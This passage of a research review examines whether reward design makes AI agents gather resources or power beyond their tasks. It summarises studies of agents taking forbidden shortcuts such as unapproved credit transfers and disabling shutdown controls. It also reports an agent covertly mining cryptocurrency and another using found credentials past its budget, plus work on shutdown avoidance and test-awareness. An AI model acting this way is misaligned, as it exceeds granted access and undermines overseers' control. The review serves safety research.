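*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer, because its agent has to search for information. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, which the agent can search up to five times. For the hardest questions, the agent needs the result of one search to know what to search for next. One copy of the agent earned rewards only for correct answers. Another also earned 0.1 whenever it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved.

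This bonus slightly favours reading more than the question requires. If eight attempts at a question each picked two paragraphs at random, a given attempt's set would be unique 85% of the time. With five paragraphs each, that rises to 97%. The difference adds only about 0.012 to the reward, compared with 1 for a correct answer, but an extra search may carry no penalty.

The table shows how many of 100 such questions each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts.

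| Agent | Solved | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77 | – | – |
| Task reward only | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Task reward and novelty bonus | 78 | 4 | 3 |

The bonus therefore seems to have expanded the agent's abilities less than the task reward alone did. But a memory conflict on the researchers' computers stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. The agent without the bonus had also solved only 78 at step 850, so the shorter training could explain the whole gap. Zhai and colleagues treat the result as only indicative. They also suggest that the bonus had little left to add, because the untrained agent already produced about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question.

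For the agent with the bonus, they report how many questions it solved but not how much it searched. An agent that had learned to keep reading after finding the answer would get the same score as one that stopped.

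## How does this differ from acquisition learned through task rewards?

An agent trained only to complete tasks can also learn to gather things, because gathering often helps. In the key world, an agent rewarded for entering the fifth locked room learns to fetch the key, and so does an agent given a novelty bonus. The two agents may behave identically until something such as the task or the reward changes.

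### Where the two routes differ

| | Task reward | Reward for novelty, skills or control |
|---|---|---|
| Why training reinforces acquisition | A completed task follows it | It earns reward directly, or soon leads to something that does |
| When the objective stops favouring it | When the task doesn't need it, if gathering has a cost | When the intrinsic reward runs out, which may never happen |
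| Whether it needs foresight | Only for resources whose use the agent hasn't experienced | No, if the reward comes at once |
| How it transfers to new tasks | To whatever the agent expects to need, or has a habit of taking | To whatever is unfamiliar or adds options, useful or not |
| What a designer can remove | Access to the resource, or the need for it | The reward term |

A task reward arrives late. An agent choosing at random in the hall has a one in four chance of taking the key and then a one in eleven chance of entering the fifth locked room, so only one attempt in 44 earns the reward within two actions. A bonus for unfamiliar situations could reward the agent as soon as it holds the key.

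Once training has reinforced picking up the key, however, neither agent needs foresight to do it. Each can take the key simply because reward used to follow. Foresight matters for resources that were missing from training. If an agent can work out that a ladder would help it reach a window, it may fetch the first ladder it sees, even without a bonus for ladders. Omohundro and Bostrom had this kind of acquisition in mind. It should stop when the agent no longer expects the resource to help.

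*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent fetching coffee, whose survival is useful only until the coffee arrives. Its greater concern is policies with broad final goals, because these goals make survival and resources useful on a much larger scale and for much longer.

A designer can delete an intrinsic reward, although the agent's habits may remain. A task reward has no equivalent term to delete, because the key is useful only because of the locks. The designer can instead remove the key, make the agent give something up to get it, or include tasks that don't need it. Penalising acquisition directly is riskier. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that seeking power often produces results that earn reward, so negative feedback could teach a policy to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely.

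### How a means can become a habit

An agent that needs the key for most of its goals loses little reward by always taking it. If γ = 0.9 and the key world's ten side rooms are equally likely goals, always taking the key earns 0.90 on average, compared with 0.92 for taking it only when the goal requires it. With 98 locked rooms instead of eight, the difference shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and training may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the situations that expose a wrong goal make up at most a fraction ε of training, training can still end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

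Task rewards can train an agent to collect things it doesn't need. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment with keys and chests that Thorstad discusses. Their agent earned a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Half the keys were useless, and the delay lowered its discounted return.

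The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had. This looks more like a habit triggered by seeing a key than like valuing keys for what they can do. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys partly because chances to collect them come up more often than the actual reward.

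Training can correct such habits if it includes cases where the resource is useless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a simpler version of the task and varied the share of training mazes with surplus keys. With standard training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until that share reached about 10%. In a different game, Langosco and colleagues' agent had learned to run to the right instead of towards a coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this error.

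Abdel Sadek and colleagues also had a program select the mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. The most flexible version prevented the error even when surplus-key mazes were extremely rare, but only if the program could calculate the best score exactly. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, the same method did worse than standard training.

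*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar problem in a game where agents gather apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained in 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples in longer games than one trained in 200-step episodes. Training in 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agent then sometimes played with no monsters left. Adding more kinds of monster would presumably not have helped, since shields would still have been useful in every episode.

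A habit could also turn into something more like a value. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) mentions that an agent might come to want power for its own sake because having power accompanied good performance in training. An agent trained only on tasks would then seek a resource as if designers had rewarded it for having it. But an agent doesn't need to value power for its own sake to resist shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent with some goal consistent with its training rewards is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

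Designers can cause the same convergence by rewarding a means directly. Marklund and colleagues give a simple example in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads to severe misalignment. The same can happen in the key world. Suppose leaving through the exit earns 1, and the designer adds 0.02 for every step the agent holds the key. Holding the key forever is worth 0.2 when γ = 0.9, so the agent leaves, but it is worth 2 when γ = 0.99, so the agent never leaves.

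### Learning to gather information from task success

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) taught a language model to gather information without rewarding it for doing so. They wrote ten groups of text tasks that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Battleship, murder mysteries and customer service. An 8-billion-parameter model tried each training task at least 20 times. Training then made the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns more likely, and a failed or much slower attempt less likely.

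After training on about 22,500 attempts, the model's average success rate across the ten groups rose by 47% in relative terms, and it needed fewer turns. The skill also transferred to some tasks it hadn't practised. In one test, the model had 20 tries to find which of several levers gave the highest reward. Training on the other nine groups raised its success rate from 42% to 62%, although it had never practised with levers. Training on other groups barely helped it in Mastermind, a code-guessing game.

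Tajwar and colleagues contrast their approach with intrinsic motivation because they want the model to gather only the information a task requires, not everything it could know. Their training encourages this by favoring the quickest success, much as a discount factor below 1 discourages unnecessary trips for the key. A reward for success alone would give the model no reason to stop asking questions once it had the answer. Tajwar and colleagues measured success and speed, which don't show whether the model would still ask questions when a task needed no information.

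None of these studies, or the earlier ones on novelty and skills, trains one agent on tasks and a matched agent on an intrinsic reward, then compares how much they acquire once the rewards stop. Hafner's experiment in Crafter comes closest, since its two main agents shared most of their design, but it measured what they collected while they were still earning their rewards.

### Does reinforcement learning make language models more power-seeking?

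*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The title refers to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. The paper's benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks that cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception.

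In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the 76 tasks to 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. They used a single model because finished models usually differ in much more than whether they had reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to answer their question by comparing them. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses scoring 0.5 or more as instrumental.

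| Stage of training | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the rate then fell well below its starting point. Thirteen tasks that drew an instrumental response after supervised training no longer did at the end, while three changed the other way. The p-values for the two tests of this drop are 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in the main text. All four are below the usual 0.05 threshold, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, but it is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

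The peak is less certain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average but on only 55% at step 200, not much better than tossing a coin. Agreement reached 88% for the final model, partly because both judges found few instrumental responses there. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised training to 22.4% at the end, but Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the versions in between.

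The researchers suggest that rewarding correct answers to maths or coding problems gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Later training may also have made instrumental responses less likely without removing whatever produces them. Changes in how long the model reasoned could have affected the scores too, because the researchers cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model trained to reason at length.

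The tasks also measure what a model writes about an imagined situation, and some encourage bad answers. In one, the model plays an AI organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is asked for any steps that people might not notice right away. The study is useful evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't steadily increase such answers, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would gather things it didn't need.

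### When do agents take what they aren't allowed to?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents' actions instead. Each of its seven tasks gave an agent files, tools, an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The official procedure is to scale down services and request an extension, and the shortcut is to transfer credits from another team without approval. Shortcuts in other tasks include running a job on an account with higher privileges and disabling the controls that would shut down a training run.

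The researchers created eight variants of every task and ran ten models three times on each variant, for 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. None of the other six models exceeded 6.5%. The table shows how often the agents took the shortcut in six of the variants.

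| Variant | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Standard: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The task is described as critical | 4 |
| The rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, while telling agents that the task was critical had no effect. A separate review of the 86 cases found evidence in 83 that the agent was taking a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first. When two agents were each 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 transferred exactly 500 from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

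This pattern fits acquisition as a means to an end much better than a general desire to acquire. If the agents had wanted extra credits or access for their own sake, they would probably have taken them more than once in 210 runs when they were free to. The comparison is limited because only some of the shortcuts involve gaining a resource, and an agent may not have noticed a shortcut it didn't need.

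Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that they recorded behaviour, which doesn't show why the models acted as they did. An agent might transfer credits because it reasons that this will complete the task, has learned to use whatever tool works, or misreads the rules. When the researchers repeated the blocked version of three tasks with the two Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles cut this to four, as did an explicit statement of the rule or an official way to report the problem.

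### Two incidents of unrequested acquisition

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built the shortcut into their tasks, but *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case that nobody planned. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, a language-model agent for programming, when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a break-in or a configuration error. But the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions responsible. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

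No prompt had called for either, and the agent needed neither for its tasks. The team responded by creating training examples of safe behaviour. It also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

*Let It Flow* calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects", but mining is instrumental only if the agent had some use for the money, and the account describes none. The agent may have been carrying out a plan or reproducing commands from code it had seen earlier in training. If its reward depended only on completing the task, training would not have discouraged mining that didn't interfere with the task. The incident shows that an agent can take resources without being asked, but the firewall alerts are consistent with all of these explanations.

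The second case is smaller but better documented. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to improve another model within a fixed budget for computing services. In one run, the agent was Claude Opus 5, and the only advanced model it was allowed to use to produce training data was Opus 5 itself. Soon after starting, it found the login details the researchers used to run the agent, which they paid for separately from this budget. It wrote scripts to compare its remaining budget before and after each request, and used the login to send requests to about 14 models.

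The agent had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, when a monitoring program flagged them. The researchers stopped the run and left it out of their results. The budget checks suggest the agent was finding out whether this access was free. But the run ended before the agent had done anything with the access, so we can't tell whether it would have used the other models to improve its results or was only testing what the login could do.

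An ordinary task reward is enough to explain the 15 requests, because access to other models could have helped with the assigned job. A shortage of money is a less likely explanation, since the six agents in Meng and colleagues' main experiment spent between 6% and 83% of their budgets. But an agent that wanted resources for their own sake might have made the same requests.

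## How can an acquisitive disposition be detected and its cause tested?

Incidents like Claude Opus 5's 15 unauthorised requests do not establish the agent's motive, because nobody can go back and change the task or the reward to see whether it would have acted differently. In an experiment, researchers can change the task and the reward one at a time.

### What would count as evidence?

A test for an acquisitive disposition must use a task whose requirements are known. In the key world, an agent can reach the exit without the key, so a policy that takes the key first has taken more than the task requires. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built mazes on the same principle. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, only an agent that values keys for their own sake makes long detours to collect them all.

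If taking the key doesn't reduce the agent's return, a policy that is indifferent to the key might still take it. The test should therefore require a detour to fetch the key, then lengthen it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a one-action detour reduces the return of an agent heading for the exit by 10%, and a five-action detour reduces it by 41%. The largest reduction at which the policy still takes the key shows how strong the tendency is.

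The behaviour should also carry over to unfamiliar settings. A policy that picks up only the kind of key it saw in training has a narrow habit, while one that also collects spare passwords and memory has a more general tendency. Finally, the tester has to switch off the bonus, freeze the weights and remove the outer loop, including any prompt to explore. Otherwise Voyager would count as acquisitive because it is prompted to explore.

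Testers also have to distinguish gathering from blundering. Langosco and colleagues did this in a small grid world by calculating whether a route looked more like the work of an agent pursuing a goal or of a mechanism without one. Policies that reliably reached a place, whether or not it was the right one, were rated goal-directed with a probability above 99.9%, and one that got stuck was rated at 7%. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, but a tester can still check that the agent is able to fetch the key by including tasks that require it.

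A network's value estimates are a poor substitute for watching its behavior. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, the estimate was highest at the wall where the coin usually lay, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

### Do current agents take more than they need?

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven language models administer a Linux computer and looked for actions that went beyond what each task required. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. The corrected rates ranged from 0% to 5.6% per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it saw the names of later tasks, guessed what they involved and started on them unasked. This overreach looks more like confusion than a desire for power.

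As a check, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, and the judge flagged every run. The judge can therefore detect blatant cases, but it could have missed subtler ones, because the researchers had tuned it to ignore unneeded administrator rights where using them was standard practice.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates with a narrower test. Each of its 544 scenarios offered three tools with limited access and three with broader access, and any of the six could do the job. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 used a broader tool before trying all the limited ones in under 10% of cases, but Qwen3-8B did so in 65%.

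The researchers made the limited tools fail temporarily, for instance with a connection error. GPT-5.2 picked a broader tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This timing suggests that it usually picked a broader tool because the limited ones had failed, since an agent that wanted access for its own sake would have no reason to wait for failures.

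*FORTIS* (2026) identifies other ordinary reasons why agents take permissions they don't need, such as a preference for tools that require fewer inputs. A count of unneeded permissions will therefore exaggerate acquisitiveness unless the tools with fewer permissions are equally convenient and reliable. Training can reduce the excess whatever its cause. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports a reduction of 7 percentage points in a small model, which kept its earlier capabilities.

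### Scoring curiosity and power-seeking separately

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat curiosity and power-seeking as two of five "misaligned motives". They tested 13 models, including three both with and without extended reasoning, and put every score on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Motive | Test | Items | What raises the score |
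|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Ambiguous requests | 200 | Asking for the missing information |
| Curiosity | Multiple-choice decisions | 150 | Exploring the unknown despite a safety cost |
| Power-seeking | Multiple-choice questions with no task to complete | 1,000 | Choosing the option that brings power |
| Power-seeking | Plans for a task, under growing pressure | 400 | Planning to gather resources or power, especially early on |

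Curiosity scores were generally low, while power-seeking scores were intermediate and varied a lot between models. In Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers later retrained, neither score exceeded 0.3, but the scores for self-preservation, bias towards AI and sycophancy all did. Extended reasoning raised the average score across the five motives by 18–33% in the Qwen models.

Huang and colleagues don't report whether the models that scored high on curiosity also scored high on power-seeking. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because the 13 models differ in size, training data and much else. The curiosity score is also a doubtful measure of a drive, since asking what an ambiguous request means is usually a way of being helpful. The power-seeking tests are better suited to measuring a drive because they separate seeking power when there is no task from seeking it to complete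 one. But the models only answered questions and described plans, with no opportunity to acquire anything.

The researchers multiply the average motive score by scores for dangerous capabilities and for evading monitoring. Across models, the product correlated at 0.84 with the rate of undetected dangerous behaviour in 400 simulated cases. This supports the combined score, not the curiosity score alone. Some of the cases also gave the agent a motive. In one that the researchers label as curiosity, the system prompt told the agent to hide a copy of malicious software before deleting the original, so an agent that did this was following instructions.

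### Agents that see the answer and ignore it

Language-model agents may be less curious than people assume. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, for example in a file called "solution.sh". They recorded how often agents saw the solution and how often the agents opened or ran it.

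| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | At most 6% |

An AI judge read the agents' reasoning in the runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it. It found no case where an agent suspected a trap, and in at most 5% of these runs the agent preferred to solve the task itself. In at least half of these runs on every benchmark, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. The agents were able to use it. When the instructions told gpt-oss-120b to run the file, it did so 95% of the time.

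Giving gpt-oss-120b more reasoning raised its use of the solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%, so models stronger than the three tested may well notice more. Adding a file-editing tool made agents less likely to investigate what they had seen. All three attempts to train agents to use such discoveries failed.

These results make it risky to assume that a model that explores competently will investigate whatever it comes across. They don't measure acquisition beyond a task's needs, because the solution was useful enough that even an agent with no curiosity had a reason to open it. But they do expose a problem for tests of acquisition, since an agent that leaves a spare key alone may be showing restraint or may not have noticed it. The tester should record whether the agent saw each item and whether its reasoning mentioned it.

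### Estimating control from transcripts

Counting unneeded items requires someone to list them in advance. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, avoid this by estimating how much an agent's actions affect what happens later. Their method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment, the version based on actual behaviour:

1. From each transcript, the program takes an observation, the action that followed and a randomly chosen later observation.
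2. A language model turns these texts into lists of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation come out similar.
3. Neural networks learn to pick the real later observation out of a set of decoys from other transcripts. They do this once with the current observation alone and once with the action as well.
4. The estimate is the average advantage of knowing the action:

empowerment ≈ average of [score(later, given now and action) − score(later, given now)]

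In two small puzzles where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80–0.94 with those values. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the estimates closely tracked task performance in three of four areas but not in the fourth, shopping, and the correlation across all four combined was only 0.39.

Some high estimates were misleading. One Qwen model scored high in the simulated Reddit partly because it visited outside websites, including the real Reddit, in 41% of its runs. In a customer-service test, weak models made up invalid tool calls, and the method counted the variety of error messages they got back as influence.

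Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could detect an agent gaining access. GPT-4o had to find a password and log in before it could do its work, and succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the estimates are rough, but the difference is clear. However, the task required the login, and the researchers caution that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. They suggest using the method for preliminary screening. Someone would then have to check whether the task needed the access.

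The method could also miss an agent that always hoards. An agent that always takes the key in the key world has no effective empowerment at that step, because its action is fully predictable.

### A matched experiment

To find out what causes an acquisitive disposition, researchers would need to train copies of one starting model that differ only in their reward. Five groups would practise the same tasks in the same buildings:

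| Group | Reward |
|---|---|
| Task | Completing the task |
| Novelty | Task reward plus a count bonus that starts afresh each episode |
| Information | Task reward plus information gain |
| Empowerment | Task reward plus one-step empowerment |
| Bounded | Task reward plus a novelty bonus for at most three new rooms per episode |

The bonuses, especially the empowerment bonus, have to be small enough for every group to learn its tasks. The researchers would then compare agents once each could complete, say, 90% of unseen tasks, including tasks that need the key. They would also test the untrained starting model.

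Agents with a bonus will have handled more keys during training, so they may simply have learned more about what keys can do. To check this, the researchers could pool the records from all five groups and train new agents on them, calculating each group's reward from the same events. Any remaining difference between the groups would come from the reward and not from the experience.

For the test, the researchers would switch off every bonus, fix the weights and offer keys, software tools, permissions and computing time that the task doesn't need, at several prices and in both familiar and unfamiliar settings. The choice of items can separate the possible drives:

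| Unneeded item | Habit of taking keys | Drive for novelty | Drive for information | Drive for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of a key the agent holds | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| An unfamiliar, fully described ornament | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| An unread file about the building | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |
| A familiar permission with known effects | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it |

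If the bonuses have no lasting effect, all five groups should take equally little once there is a penalty for taking items. If the bonuses create only habits, the groups with a bonus should take more keys than the task group in familiar buildings but ignore spare permissions and computing time. Further training on the task alone, with a penalty for taking keys, should then remove the habit, provided the agents sometimes leave the keys behind.

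A lasting drive would show up in unfamiliar settings and even when following it meant a real sacrifice, and each group would prefer the kind of thing its bonus had rewarded. The bounded group should stop after a few items if its policy has learned the limit, but it will behave like the novelty group if the policy has learned only to look for new things.

Agents that gather only as a means to an end should take whatever a later task is likely to need, and stop when they learn that no more tasks will follow. The task group should do this as much as the other groups. *Instrumental Choices* also gives reason to expect this pattern, because its agents almost never took a shortcut that was allowed but useless.

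### What could still mislead

Measuring rare behaviour takes many test runs. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate requires about 435 test runs per group. But testing one trained agent 435 times measures only that agent's behaviour, and two training runs with the same reward can produce different agents, so each group would need perhaps ten separately trained agents.

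Groups matched on task success can still differ in other skills. Agents trained to explore may be better at finding hidden keys, which gives them more chances to take one. Struggling agents may also take more. In Azarm and colleagues' tests, tasks lasting 16–20 turns led to flagged behaviour nearly nine times as often as tasks lasting five or fewer. The fairest comparison would use only runs in which the agent saw the item and was making normal progress without it.

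Language models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. The models in Huang and colleagues' study averaged 0.71 on situational awareness, which covers recognising a stage of development and spotting monitoring programs. Azarm and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, but a model may not write down its suspicions.

Small agents trained from scratch in a grid world have no concept of a test, although they may be a poor guide to language models. Running the experiment on both would help, because if the groups ranked in the same order in both, test awareness would be unlikely to explain the differences between the groups.
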